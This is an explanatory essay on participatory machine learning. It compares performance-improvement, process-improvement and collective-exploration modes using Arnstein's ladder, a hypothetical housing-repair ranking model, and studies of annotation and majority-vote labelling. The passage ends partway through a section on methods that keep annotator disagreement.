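# Three Modes of Participation in Machine Learning and What Each Is For

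## What participation in machine learning means and where the idea came from

Participatory AI, also known as participatory machine learning, means involving people outside the development team in building, assessing or governing an AI system. Participants can include paid image labellers, guests at a design workshop, and a community that owns the recordings of its own speech. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) discusses two cases of participation that differ in how much control the participants had. To build ImageNet, a benchmark collection of roughly 14 million pictures, researchers recruited more than 49,000 workers in 167 countries through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace to filter and check the images, a task the researchers had fixed. In New Zealand in 2018, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language over ten days. They set the terms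 on which anyone could build from the recordings, and then had to take active steps to keep companies from obtaining the data.

### Where people can enter

A machine learning system is software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Building and running one takes several stages, and outsiders can participate in any of them.

- Choosing the problem: somebody decides what the system should predict or produce, and for whom. Residents or patients can help frame that question, or argue that nobody should build the system.
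- Collecting and annotating data: people supply the examples and attach labels or judgements to them (annotation), so that developers can train or test a model on them.
- Training: developers adjust the model until its outputs fit the examples. Outsiders contribute when they correct outputs or rank options and the developers feed those choices back in.
- Evaluation: the team measures how well the model works. Outsiders can judge its outputs, hunt for biases or deliberately try to make it fail, which practitioners call red-teaming.
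- Deployment: an organisation puts the system to use, and staff and users fit it into their work, report its errors and often absorb them.
- Oversight: auditors, affected groups or citizens' juries (small panels of lay people who hear evidence and reach a verdict) examine the system and press for changes or for its withdrawal.

The stage at which people join matters because early decisions limit later ones. Someone who joins at evaluation can point out that a speech model does badly on her dialect, but by then the team has settled the purpose and gathered the data. Bondre, writing for the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, argues that a right to refuse becomes workable when people join while the problem is being defined rather than while a solution is being refined. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Delgado and colleagues,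 who analysed published projects, interviewed practitioners and found that most participatory efforts come after the core decisions about a system's architecture. The research institute Data & Society (2023) makes the same complaint about industry, where user input rarely arrives in time to change a model or its data substantially. Joining early doesn't guarantee influence either, since a company can consult people from the start and still make every decision itself.

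Researchers disagree about who counts as a participant. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, count nearly everybody whose activity feeds a model, including the photographers whose pictures ended up in ImageNet, the drivers whose phones supply Google Maps with traffic data, and the people who sort photos in a reCAPTCHA test. They define participation this broadly because once developers acknowledge such activity as participation, it becomes harder to overlook the imbalance of power in it and the duties that follow, such as asking for consent, offering an opt-out and paying for the work. Birhane and colleagues count only people who know that they are participating, and they connect "passive" participation with surveillance and violations of privacy.

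The wide sense of participation helps someone judging a project find the people to whom it owes something, but it is a poor basis for giving the project credit for being participatory. A firm does not become participatory by harvesting clicks, and Sloane and colleagues do not suggest that it does.

### Three modes and the range between them

Birhane and colleagues think it is futile to look for a single definition of participation, and instead sort projects by their aims. They identify three modes of participation. Each mode is defined by its aim, and its roles and decisions follow from that aim.

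In participation for performance improvement, people help make a dataset or model more accurate, robust or diverse, usually through tasks the developers have defined in advance. In participation for process improvement, which Birhane and colleagues also call methodological innovation, people inform the design of a system through surveys, focus groups or co-design sessions, while the designers decide the project's scope. In participation for collective exploration, a community's own needs guide the work, and its members can question the project itself or drop it.

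These categories overlap. Birhane and colleagues place them on a range from better accuracy and data quality to social reform and the redistribution of power and resources. Redistribution here means a lasting transfer of decision-making, ownership or money to people who did not have them before. A project can sit at more than one point on that range. For example, a community that sets out to look after its own language may well get a more accurate speech model as a by-product.

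### Where the aims came from

All of these aims are older than participatory AI. In the late 1970s, researchers in Scandinavia began working with trade unions on the computer systems that employers were bringing into factories and offices. Routine work was already being automated, but according to Elmqvist and colleagues, employers were increasingly automating jobs that took training or craft, and automation was reaching health care too, including nursing. Unions feared that people would lose their jobs or be left with jobs that took less skill. The researchers proposed treating the computer as a tool that a skilled worker controls rather than a system that shapes what the worker does. This required designers to learn how people actually did the work and workers to learn what the technology could do.

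Birhane and colleagues describe the goal of this work as workplace democracy, a structured dialogue that would give workers more say over wages and the allocation of tasks. In one strand, the Collective Resource Approach, researchers shared knowledge about new technologies so that unions could bargain over them from a stronger position.

Large American corporations took up participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s for another purpose, to make better products in less time and at lower cost. Designers of office technology were far removed from its daily use, and involving end users narrowed that gap. Birhane and colleagues, drawing on a history by Peter Asaro, grant that consumers got improved products. But the users who helped with the design did not necessarily benefit, and they were very unlikely to gain any power.

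The two design traditions already shared a name but had different aims. A typist trying out a prototype in Denmark might have spent the afternoon much as a typist in California did, but her union could then use what she had learned in negotiations, whereas in California the manufacturer would just have used it to revise the design. Elmqvist and colleagues similarly point out that participatory design today shares many techniques with co-design and ordinary interaction design but uses them to serve different principles. The contrast is not absolute, though, because they also note that having influence over new technology made Scandinavian workers less resistant to it, which probably suited their employers too.

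Participatory action research is another precursor, and an earlier one according to Data & Society. In this approach, the people who live with a problem identify it, work with researchers to solve it, and build local power to make decisions along the way. Much of it developed in the Global South, where the Colombian sociologist Orlando Fals Borda and the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire were among its best-known figures. Of the three traditions, it is closest to collective exploration, because the agenda starts with the community and there may be no product.

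Participation also has roots in colonial rule. In the 1920s, British colonial officials in Africa governed through local chiefs and existing structures of authority. Birhane and colleagues count this as participation used for domination, because the involvement of local rulers made colonial rule look legitimate and helped to enforce it.

Birhane and colleagues observe that AI research largely missed the waves of participatory work that reached personal computing and other software of similar age. That changed when researchers moved from systems built on logic to systems that learn from large amounts of data, because people had to produce and label the data. Much of the first large-scale participation in AI was therefore piecework. Calls for a different kind of involvement grew after machine learning tools caused problems in criminal justice, health care and hiring.

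### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known test of whether participation is meaningful comes from American city planning. The Economic Opportunity Act of 1964 called for "maximum feasible participation" by the communities that anti-poverty programmes affected, and officials and residents soon fought over what the phrase meant. Arnstein, who had been an adviser on the subject in the federal housing department, argued in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) that citizen participation is citizen power. She ranked eight kinds of participation by how far citizens determine the outcome.

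| Rung | Group | What citizens get |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Full managerial power |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | A majority of the seats where decisions fall |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Negotiation and trade-offs with those in power |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A chance to advise, while officials keep the right to decide |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | A hearing, with no assurance that it will count |
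| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Information, mostly flowing one way |
| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Activities meant to "cure" them |
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | Places on rubber-stamp committees |

Arnstein wrote that participation without redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the ...". She argued that it lets those in charge claim to have considered every side while only some sides benefit, which preserves the status quo. One of her examples is a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, about a grant proposal that the 300 residents attending had no part in drafting. Officials told them that this was participation in planning and called for a show of hands on each component, such as a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood.

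Another of Arnstein's examples is relevant to anyone who collects people's preferences. Repeated surveys found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds for their neighbourhood. Most had answered without knowing what else was on offer, and had assumed that a small request was more likely to be granted. Arnstein suggests that playgrounds might not have ranked so high if the mothers had known that prepaid health insurance was a possibility. The surveys may therefore have recorded the answers accurately and still misled the people who paid for them.

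Participation below the sixth rung can still have value, as an example from Arnstein shows. In Denver, planners had assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners and residents then agreed to set up credit institutions instead of consumer education. This was consultation, and it changed the plan, but nothing guaranteed that it would do so the next time.

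Arnstein acknowledged the ladder's limits. Neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and real programmes might have 150 rungs with less distinct boundaries. The ladder also omits the main obstacles to reaching the upper rungs. She took these to include racism and paternalism among the powerful and, among the powerless, the difficulty of organising a representative group when people have good reason for distrust. She also pointed out that poor residents could be hired on any of the eight rungs, because an employer might want their skills or might want to keep them quiet. For the same reason, hiring community members to work on an AI project is weak evidence that they share power over it.

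Researchers who assess AI using the ladder mostly place it on the lower rungs. In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) place users in traditional AI practice at informing or consultation at best. Elmqvist and colleagues report that Corbett and colleagues reached a similar result for scholarship on participatory AI. But the ladder sorts projects by who decides, while the three modes sort them by what participation is for, so a project's rung does not determine its mode. For example, a community with full control of a project might want only an accurate spell-checker from it.

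### Reasons for involving people, and participation-washing

In 1989, twenty years after Arnstein, Daniel Fiorino complained in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* that few political terms were used as imprecisely as "participation". Fiorino worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency and had seen how participation programmes could go wrong. A water-planning programme in North Carolina had used seventeen participatory methods, from slide shows to goal-setting workshops, but more than half of the participants still represented an organised interest group.

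In 1990 Fiorino sorted the arguments for involving lay people in decisions about environmental risk into three kinds. Instrumental arguments treat participation as a means to some other goal. Webler and Tuler (1998), in *How To Do Environmental Decision Making*, give the example of an agency that involves the public to avoid expensive lawsuits. Substantive arguments are that lay people notice things experts miss. Kiss (2014), in *Why Should the Public Participate in Environmental Decision-Making?*, reports Fiorino's claim in a stronger form, that lay judgements about risk are as sound as those of experts and in some circumstances sounder. Normative arguments are that in a democracy, people affected by a decision ought to have a part in it, whether or not this improves the decision.

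Webler and Tuler add that opponents argue against participation on the same three grounds. Birhane and colleagues do not oppose participation, but they raise a normative concern, insisting that exercises organized by private companies cannot substitute for democratic politics.

The reasons do not correspond one-to-one with the modes. A hospital might run design workshops for a diagnostic tool because nurses know the work, because it hopes that they will then accept the tool, or because it thinks they have a right to a say. The workshops could look the same from outside until the nurses object to the whole idea. A manager who only wanted acceptance (the instrumental reason) has then failed, but one who thinks the nurses have a right to a say (the normative reason) has to consider giving way. The normative reason seems to be the rare one. In *How to build a campfire?*, van Uffelen, ten Caat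 and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case for participatory modelling, in which stakeholders help to build computer models (of energy systems, in their work), and found that few authors argue for it on normative grounds.

Participation-washing is presenting a project as participatory when participants had little influence on it. Sloane and colleagues warned about it in machine learning after seeing it in development agencies that manufacture local consent and in planning procedures that lend legitimacy to injustice. Van Uffelen and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which organisers defend an outcome simply because stakeholders took part, although those stakeholders may have had false information and other affected people may not have been included. The fault lies in how the project is described, so a company that pays people to label images and calls it labelling is not participation-washing,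 even if the labellers have no influence and their poor pay is objectionable on other grounds. It would be participation-washing if the company told the public that communities shaped its model.

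## How to tell what a project's participation is for

Whether a project describes its participation fairly depends on what the participation is for, and the method alone rarely shows that. Birhane and colleagues put community data labelling under performance improvement and crowdsourcing under process improvement, although a lot of crowdsourcing is data labelling. Asking organisers about their motives helps only a little, because one organisation can have several. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* (2025), a non-profit's handbook for companies new to working with the public, lists a better product, higher profits, good publicity and the personal convictions of staff as motives, and the people running a single workshop could have all four.

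It is more informative to look at which decisions participants can affect and what happens when they give an inconvenient answer.

### Five questions

Birhane and colleagues offer seventeen questions for people planning participatory work, meant as an aid to reflection rather than a checklist. The five questions below draw on that list and on their account of the three modes, and are enough to classify most projects.

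1. Who set the goal? Find out when somebody first wrote down what the system should do, and whether any participants had joined by then.
2. What may participants change? The answer might be the labels, the screen, the rules that the model follows, or decisions from an earlier stage. Birhane and colleagues ask, for example, whether the team could collect its data again because of what participants said.
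3. May they say that the system should not exist? Organisers who welcome criticism do not meet this test unless they would also have to stop.
4. How long do they stay? It could be an hour, a series of meetings or the whole life of the system.
5. Who benefits from the result, and who owns it? The result includes the data as well as the model, and any money that either of them earns.

The table gives the typical answers for each mode, following Birhane and colleagues.

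| Question | Performance improvement | Process improvement | Collective exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The researchers or developers, who usually fix everyone's role too | Mostly the designers, though participants can discuss the goal and sometimes shift it | The community, starting from its own needs and plans |
| What may participants change? | One component, such as a dataset or model, through set tasks | How the product or service works, within the designers' bounds | Anything, from the definition of the problem to the collection of data |
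| May they say the system should not exist? | No, and they may not know its larger purpose | No | Yes, and they can drop the project |
| How long do they stay? | Usually for one small task or session, sometimes longer | For one session or a short series | For a long time, at a slow pace |
| Who benefits or owns the result? | The developers get a better model; participants may get nothing | Organisers aim for benefit on both sides, such as profit for a firm and a better product for its users | The community, which also gains from the process itself; any product is a by-product |

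Whether participants can reject the system most clearly distinguishes collective exploration from the other two modes. What they are allowed to change best distinguishes performance improvement from process improvement. How long they participate is weaker evidence, since people can label data for years without gaining any say over the model. Ownership needs a separate check in the contract or data licence, because Birhane and colleagues raise the question but say little about who typically owns what in each mode.

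If the answers fall in different columns, the project probably includes more than one kind of participation, and it is better to classify each activity separately than to give the whole project one label.

### One housing-repair model, three projects

Suppose a city's housing department receives 500 repair requests a month, most with a photo, and its inspectors can make 400 visits. The department wants a model that ranks the requests so that inspectors see the worst problems first. It could involve tenants in any of three ways.

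In a labelling project, the department pays sixty tenants to score 3,000 old photos for severity, from 1 to 5, using a written guide. The tenants may well spot things that office staff miss, such as mould under fresh paint. But this is participation for performance improvement, because the department set the goal, the tenants can change only the labels, the work ends after a fortnight, and the department owns the labels and the model.

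Participation succeeds here if it makes the ranking more accurate, and that accuracy has to be measured against something other than the tenants' own labels. The department could send inspectors to 1,000 flats without showing them any ranking, then have two models rank the requests from those flats, one trained on the tenants' labels and the other on labels from office staff. If inspectors found serious problems in 75 of the first model's top 100 and only 60 of the second's, the participation would have served its purpose, even if all sixty tenants disliked the idea of ranking.

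In an advisory project, the department invites twenty tenants to four evening meetings and asks them what should count as urgent. They say a broken lift is an emergency in a building where people use wheelchairs, and a leak should move up the list after three reports. The department decides which suggestions to adopt. Tenants can change the model's rules this way but cannot cancel the model, so this is participation for process improvement.

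To measure success, the department would record which proposals changed the design and its reasons for rejecting the rest. It would then check whether the new ranking serves tenants better, for instance whether people who cannot leave their flats now wait less. The accuracy figure from the labelling project can't measure this, because the meetings changed what the model is supposed to predict. The score might fall from 75 to 70 because urgency as tenants define it is harder to see in a photo, and the model might still be more useful than before.

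In the third project, the department goes to the tenants' association before it buys anything and agrees in writing to accept the association's decision. Members see from the figures that ranking only changes who waits. The department receives 500 requests a month and makes 400 visits, so the backlog grows by 100 a month whatever order the inspectors work in. The members reject the model and ask instead for two more inspectors, who could each make 50 visits a month, enough to stop the backlog from growing.

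This is participation for collective exploration. It succeeds if the association had the time and information to reach its own decision, the city kept its promise, and tenants got the repairs they wanted. The project doesn't produce a model, so an evaluator who expected one would record a failure.

The third project fits collective exploration, even though the ranking model was the city's idea, because tenants could start from the repairs they needed and propose something else. If the association could only accept or reject the model, tenants would have a veto, but the city would still set the agenda. Even with the power to propose alternatives, tenants might find that the council refused to pay for the inspectors. They would have decided whether the model was used without controlling the budget, which determines how long they wait.

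### Projects that fit more than one mode

A city could also combine all three modes. The association might accept ranking on certain conditions, some of its members might help define urgency, and others might label photos. As long as the association can still stop the work, the whole project is collective exploration, even though it includes labelling. If the association only voted once and the department could then do as it liked, defining urgency is process improvement and labelling photos is performance improvement.

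Birhane and colleagues classify the Māori language recordings under two different modes. In the main text of their paper, they analyse the recordings as methodological innovation, their other name for process improvement. In the appendix, they put the same case under collective exploration and present it as participatory throughout. The appendix's classification better fits the answers to the five questions, since Māori speakers set the terms and could turn outsiders away.

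The Data Card Playbook, a collection of activities and templates for documenting datasets, also shifts between modes. Birhane and colleagues' case study treats it as performance improvement, because participants get fixed roles and clear tasks, but their appendix cites it as an industry example of process improvement. Since the modes overlap, these shifts need not be mistakes, but two careful people could classify the same project differently. Anyone who classifies a project should therefore also publish the five answers behind the classification, which are more informative than the name of the mode.

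### Sorting by relationship and by degree of say

Sloane and colleagues sort participation by the relation between the people who build a system and the people who contribute to it.

- Participation as work: people produce or refine the data, or smooth over the system's faults once it is in use, often without consent, acknowledgement or pay.
- Participation as consultation: designers call on stakeholders for short episodes, with no continuing commitment to them.
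- Participation as justice: designers and participants keep up a long partnership, with frequent contact and benefits on both sides.

Sloane and colleagues describe work and consultation as "designing for" people, and justice as "designing with" them.

These categories fit the housing projects fairly well. The labelling is work, the evening meetings are consultation, and the association's project comes closest to justice. But the two typologies disagree about people nobody invited. The department might train its model, without telling tenants, on photos they sent in with their requests. Staff on the repairs phone line might spend their mornings explaining to callers why a neighbour's leak came first. Sloane and colleagues would count both groups as participating through work. Birhane and colleagues would leave out the tenants, who did not know they were contributing, and the phone staff do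 not fit any of the modes well, because no one planned their involvement with an aim in mind. A planner who asks only official participants the five questions will overlook both groups.

A close relationship can also go with a narrow aim. The department could keep the same twenty tenants for three years, pay them properly and share its data with them, but still let them discuss only urgency. That resembles "designing with", but the aim is still process improvement because the limits on what tenants can discuss have not changed. Conversely, an association could reject the model after one angry meeting, exercising control over the agenda without forming any partnership with the designers. Sloane and colleagues allow for outside resistance under justice, and one of their examples is a residents' association in Brooklyn.

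Both typologies treat their most demanding category as hard to achieve, for different reasons. Birhane and colleagues say that collective exploration is rare in AI because it conflicts with what researchers value, such as efficiency, novelty and beating the best existing result. Sloane and colleagues put more blame on business. They think justice in design is close to a contradiction in terms for a company that profits from extracting data and spreading one product across many settings.

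*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) measures how much say participants have. It compares nine traditions, from user-centred design to deliberative theory, and arrives at a four-point spectrum. Designers can consult people, for example by having them rank policies. They can include them in a discussion of options someone else has drawn up, or collaborate with them on new options. At the far end, participants own the process, shaping the procedure and deciding the outcome. Delgado and colleagues call these points "modes" too, but they are degrees of influence, not aims. Other scales they cite, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute's five levels from "inform" to "empower", also measure influence, and all of them resemble Arnstein's ladder.

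Delgado and colleagues add a second axis to the four degrees, made up of four questions: why participation is needed, what is up for discussion, who is involved and what form it takes. A project can reach a different degree on each question. In the advisory project, tenants proposed criteria of their own, which is close to collaboration. But the department picked the twenty tenants, so the project is nearer to consultation on who is involved. If the department just called the result "co-designed", nobody would learn that it had picked the tenants.

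Birhane and colleagues' process improvement therefore covers much of Delgado and colleagues' spectrum. The department could have asked tenants in a poll to rank five criteria from its own list. That would also be process improvement, but if repeat reports were not on the list, tenants could not have added them. Ownership does not always involve collective exploration either, since the association could commission and own a ranking model and want only accuracy from it.

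The three modes are the place to start when choosing a measure of success, because they classify projects by aim and the measure depends on the aim. Delgado and colleagues' grid is better for finding where a project claims to give participants more influence than it does. They intend the grid as a description and don't imply that every project should hand over ownership. With it, they also found that none of the 80 published projects they examined let participants rule out AI.

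### The argument against a single definition

Birhane and colleagues argue against a universal definition of participation because the word covers many different aims, but variety alone doesn't prove that such a definition is futile. "Vehicle" can be defined even though it covers both bicycles and oil tankers, and participatory AI can be defined as involving people outside the development team.

The definition becomes a problem when people also want to use it as a standard. All three housing projects involve people outside the development team, but ending up with no model is a success for the association and would be a failure for the labelling project. A definition strict enough to tell good participation from bad has to include one of the aims, so projects that never had that aim will not meet it. The argument seems right if it is read as a claim about definitions that are also used as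 standards. Birhane and colleagues themselves use the word in more than one sense. They warn against confusing participation with consultation or labour, but they list surveys and data labelling among the activities under their modes.

Participation varies partly because it draws on different traditions. *Participatory AI? Begin with the Most Affected People* (Young, 2025) traces current practice to participatory design, community-based research and deliberative democracy. In deliberative democracy, its proponents look for a defensible way to decide on behalf of the public, usually by bringing together a random sample that matches the population to discuss the issue. Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran deliberative forums with thousands of participants, where one question was whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots.

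Researchers from these traditions would object to each other's best work. A community researcher might ask why Meta sampled the general public instead of seeking out the people most at risk from such chatbots. A deliberative democrat might ask what entitles a tenants' association to speak for tenants who never joined it. The Meta forums also don't fit neatly into the three modes. They belong under process improvement if the company sets the questions and makes the final decision, but Birhane and colleagues don't list legitimacy, which deliberative democrats care about most, among their aims.

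How participation is defined depends on what the definition is for. Partnership on AI's *Guiding Principles for Ethical Participatory Engagement* defines it as "any direct or indirect contribution" to creating, developing, deploying or sustaining an AI system. The definition is broad in order to make unpaid labour visible. It leads to the same duties that Sloane and colleagues name, which are consent, an opt-out and pay. Suitable pay can depend partly on how passive a contribution is and how much expertise it takes.

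*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) defines participatory AI projects in order to decide which ones belong in a public atlas. A project qualifies if it develops, deploys or maintains a system that uses AI and has a documented mechanism for affected people, community representatives or frontline workers to influence decisions. Those decisions may concern the problem, the data, the model, its deployment or its oversight. The definition excludes projects that only use public data, or that test a product on users without giving them influence over decisions.

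Each definition gives poor results when used for the other's purpose. Under Partnership on AI's definition, the sixty labellers are participants, and so is every tenant whose photo ended up in the training data. That helps the department work out whom to ask and pay, but it would not work as a rule for the atlas, because almost every machine learning project would qualify. Mushkani's definition keeps the labelling project out of the atlas unless tenants can also influence some decision, such as who may reuse the photos. But a department that used it to list the people it should compensate would leave off all sixty labellers.

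The definitions divide in the same way over a real dispute. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, study people who influence AI systems without having a direct contract with them. Their examples include Reddit moderators, who made more than 8,000 of the site's forums private in protest at its data arrangements with AI companies. Partnership on AI's definition already counts people whose posts train a model as participants, who should have been asked. Mushkani's does not, because a protest is not a mechanism that the developers set up. Ajmani and colleagues avoid the yes-or-no question by treating meaningful participation as a ladder. People must first have enough information to decide, then be free to agree or refuse, and only then can they have agency, the capacity to shape the outcome. Someone whose posts were used to train a model without her knowledge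 does not meet the first condition.

Neither definition covers refusal well. The tenants who chose inspectors over a model contributed nothing to creating or running an AI system, and they left no system for the atlas to record. Read literally, both definitions exclude the housing project in which tenants had the most control. Birhane and colleagues, by contrast, explicitly count collective refusal and deliberate abstention as participation.

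Perhaps the best evidence against a single definition is that the same sources define participation differently for different tasks. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) designs a ledger that connects people's contributions to later changes in a system, so that contributors can get credit and payment. Annotation and preference labels count as participation there if somebody can document their influence and link it to a change. The sixty labellers could therefore be participants in Mushkani's ledger while their project stayed out of Mushkani's atlas.

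Partnership on AI's 2025 handbook covers engagement led by companies. It defines participants as people outside the immediate development team or organisation whose input somebody is seeking. This excludes people whose data a company merely collects. It includes employees' friends and relatives, who are easy to recruit but, the handbook warns, may hold back criticism to protect the relationship. The sponsor can end the exercise at any time and keeps control of the data. An association whose decision binds a city does not fit this description.

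### Whether a loose term shelters participation-washing

Without a clear definition of participation, it is hard to accuse anyone of faking it. Corsi, Melis and colleagues argue in *From inclusion to illusion* that vague definitions leave participatory AI open to misuse, above all to participation-washing. Delgado and colleagues similarly find practice in the field so varied, and so short of shared principles, that it has become unaccountable. In the housing example, the department could run the labelling project and announce that it had built the model "together with tenants", which would be true under a broad enough definition.

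One reply is that critics don't need a shared definition if they hold each project to its own stated aim. Delgado and colleagues recommend that teams specify how much decision-making authority participants will have in each project, rather than treating participation as something a project either has or lacks. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* advises companies to discuss the intent of an engagement internally before recruiting anyone, and to limit in advance how they may use the findings. A department that had written down "more accurate severity scores" as its aim would find it harder to advertise the project as a partnership later.

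A stated aim is easier to check when the project also discloses some basic facts. Mushkani proposes four as a minimum:

- the stage of development at which people took part
- who they were, named as groups or organisations
- which decisions they influenced
- how their input became a decision.

An honest entry for the labelling project would record that sixty council tenants annotated data and made no decisions, and that developers trained the model on their scores. Anybody who read that entry alongside the words "together with tenants" would find the words misleading. Mushkani treats a record that lacks this information as insufficient, rather than accepting it as participatory by default. The discussion can then focus on what a project can document instead of whether it claimed participation.

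This reply counters false descriptions, which are the core of participation-washing, but it concedes something to the objection. Asking every project which decisions people influenced assumes that influence matters, so it brings back part of the stricter definition as a reporting rule. That concession seems reasonable, because the department can still run a labelling project as long as it doesn't pass the project off as something else. The rule depends on organisers telling the truth, so tenants need a way to dispute the entry, such as the corrections and critical notes that outsiders can submit to Mushkani's atlas.

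The reply is weaker when a project's organisers are honest about a poor aim. The labelling project could meet its target and disclose everything, and the tenants would still rather have had two more inspectors. Mushkani accepts that documentation cannot settle whether participation was adequate. The first question on Birhane and colleagues' list comes closer to settling this, since it is about whether the goals behind the effort support the community's interests at all. Delgado and colleagues add that a little participation is not always better than none, because a token exercise can replace a more serious one. For example, the department might cite its sixty labellers as the reason it never needed to meet the association.

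## How participation is used to improve data and models

Developers bring outsiders into data work either because they need a lot of labour or because they lack certain knowledge. ImageNet, with 14 million images and 49,000 workers, mostly needed labour. Most people can tell whether a photo shows a dog, so it mattered little which worker checked a given picture. Birhane and colleagues note that standards for ethics and documentation in this kind of work vary widely. Developers often release a dataset without mentioning the workers, and often don't give them the protections that people in a conventional research study would have.

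Labour is not enough when the right label depends on knowing a place or a language. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (2018), Frey, Patton and colleagues describe learning from two former gang members they had hired that some young people in Chicago use the clapping-hands emoji to refer to shooting someone. Even a large number of careful annotators could all mislabel the emoji as applause if they didn't know this usage.

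### From a gap in the data to checked labels

The work usually follows the same order. Developers find where the data is weak, choose people who know the language or setting, write instructions for them, and collect and check what they send in. They then combine conflicting labels, retrain the model, and measure the change on held-out data, which is data not used in training.

Bazaid and Zubiaga describe these steps in unusual detail in *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026). They built MuDAS, a dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and recruited native speakers to judge whether each comment was sexist. They wanted to fill a gap, because no existing Arabic dataset combined several dialects, annotators who spoke the dialect they were labelling, and a record of each person's judgement. Frey and colleagues found their gap when standard software for tagging parts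 of speech (noun, verb and so on) didn't work on the tweets they were studying, because the spelling and grammar were too local.

Researchers decide a lot about a dataset before any contributor takes part. Sexist comments are a small share of what people write on YouTube, so a random sample would have contained few of them. Bazaid and Zubiaga searched for videos by topic, such as divorce or women's work, because a search for slurs would have turned up mainly open abuse. They then used a language model to predict which of the 77,603 downloaded comments were sexist. The model flagged 16.8%, and the researchers sampled these more heavily, so that flagged comments made up about 42% of what the annotators saw.

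Bazaid and Zubiaga chose their annotators over three pilot rounds. At first they only required people to live in the right country, which let in some whose judgements differed sharply from everyone else's, including a participant of another nationality. They then required nationality, country of birth and current residence all to match. The final group was nine people aged 20 to 31, with two men and one woman for each dialect. This is a reasonable way to get native speakers, but older speakers might well judge differently, and their views aren't in the data.

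For a project by Frey and colleagues, Columbia University hired two young former gang members to interpret tweets, on the recommendation of a violence-prevention organisation in Chicago. Neither man thought of what he knew as expertise. Because they couldn't tell which parts were common knowledge, they left out information the researchers needed. To address this, the project had them annotate tweets alongside people who didn't know the setting, whose questions showed the two men what they needed to explain.

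Instructions determine how much annotators may use their own judgement. The MuDAS guidelines, written separately for each dialect, defined sexism, illustrated eight types of it, and listed five kinds of comment that mention women without being sexist, such as criticism of a particular woman unrelated to her gender. In a later study from the Chicago project, *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) gave their local experts no definition of aggression because they wanted to learn the experts' own. Tight guidelines make labels more consistent, but they also make it harder to tell whether the labels express the community's view or the view of whoever wrote the guidelines.

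To check the work, Bazaid and Zubiaga hid 450 comments with clear answers among the others, and every annotator got at least 95% of these right. They also repeated 96 comments from earlier batches, and annotators gave the same answer 93% of the time on average. By these measures, the annotators were almost never careless. Even so, the three annotators for each dialect all agreed on only 66% of the comments, so someone still had to turn their differing answers into labels. One Moroccan annotator called 33% of comments sexist, while another called 55% sexist.

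### Whose judgement becomes the label

The usual method is a majority vote, and its result depends on who votes. Suppose 100 people judge a type of post. In Group A, 18 of the 90 members (20%) call it harmful. In Group B, 6 of the 10 members (60%) do.

| Whom the developer counts | Share who call it harmful | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 people equally | 24% | Not harmful |
| The two groups equally | 40% | Not harmful |
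| Group B only | 60% | Harmful |

Giving the groups equal weight changes the score here but not the label. If group B's weight is *w*, the share is 60% × *w* + 20% × (1 − *w*), which exceeds 50% only when *w* is above 75%. Equal weighting would make a difference if the developer used a lower threshold, for example sending every post that scores over 30% to a human moderator. The drawback is that each group B member's judgment, including any mistaken one, then counts as much as those of nine group A members.

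Most datasets have only a few annotators per item, which makes things worse for group B. If a developer draws three people at random from a large pool with the same mix, there is a 73% chance that none of them belongs to group B. Assuming they judge independently, the chance that at least two of them will call the post harmful is only about 15%, although 24% of the pool thinks it is. If all three belong to group B, that chance is about 65%.

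This arithmetic doesn't show which group is right. Group B may flag more posts because its members understand something that group A misses, because they have more to lose if a harmful post stays up, or because they have a different threshold for what counts as harmful. Group B's label is more accurate in the ordinary sense only in the first case.

In a real counterpart to this example, Patton and colleagues had two local experts from Chicago and two social work students label the same 1,851 tweets with images. With each pair's labels merged, the experts marked 23.6% of the tweets as aggressive and the students 6.7%. The pairs marked similar shares as being about loss, 19.9% and 18.0%, so the experts weren't just more likely to apply every label.

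Some of the gap came from the experts' knowledge, such as the difference between "throwing up" a gang's hand sign, which shows allegiance, and "throwing down" the sign, which is an insult. The two pairs disagreed about aggression on 19% of all tweets, but on about 42% of those with a hand gesture in the picture. The students hardly differed from each other over gestures, so hiring more students would probably not have revealed the problem.

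But Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts and students also faced different stakes. An expert who overlooks a real threat might lose someone he knows, whereas for a student it is a minor error, and the students may have held back for fear of reinforcing stereotypes about Black teenagers. The experts also admitted that they had sometimes clicked the wrong label. So the 23.6% isn't simply the truth that the students missed. To the extent that the gap reflects knowledge, a developer should follow the experts. To the extent that it reflects the stakes, the developer is choosing which errors to risk and who will suffer from them, and can't use an accuracy score to make that choice.

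The developer faces the same choice when testing the model. A model trained on group B's labels will score poorly on a test set labelled by the whole pool, and group B will find fault with a model trained on the pool's labels. Inspectors could visit the flats to find out which labels are right for the housing department's repair model, but no such inspection can show whether a joke is harmful.

### Methods that keep the disagreement

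Some developers don't collapse the votes into one label. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, ran a competition with two tasks that take this approach. In one, entrants predicted the spread of labels for each item, known as a soft label. In the other, they predicted each annotator's label, which researchers call a perspectivist approach. In the two-group example, the soft label is 24% harmful. That records how much people disagree but not who disagrees, since it would be the same if each group had split 24 to 76.

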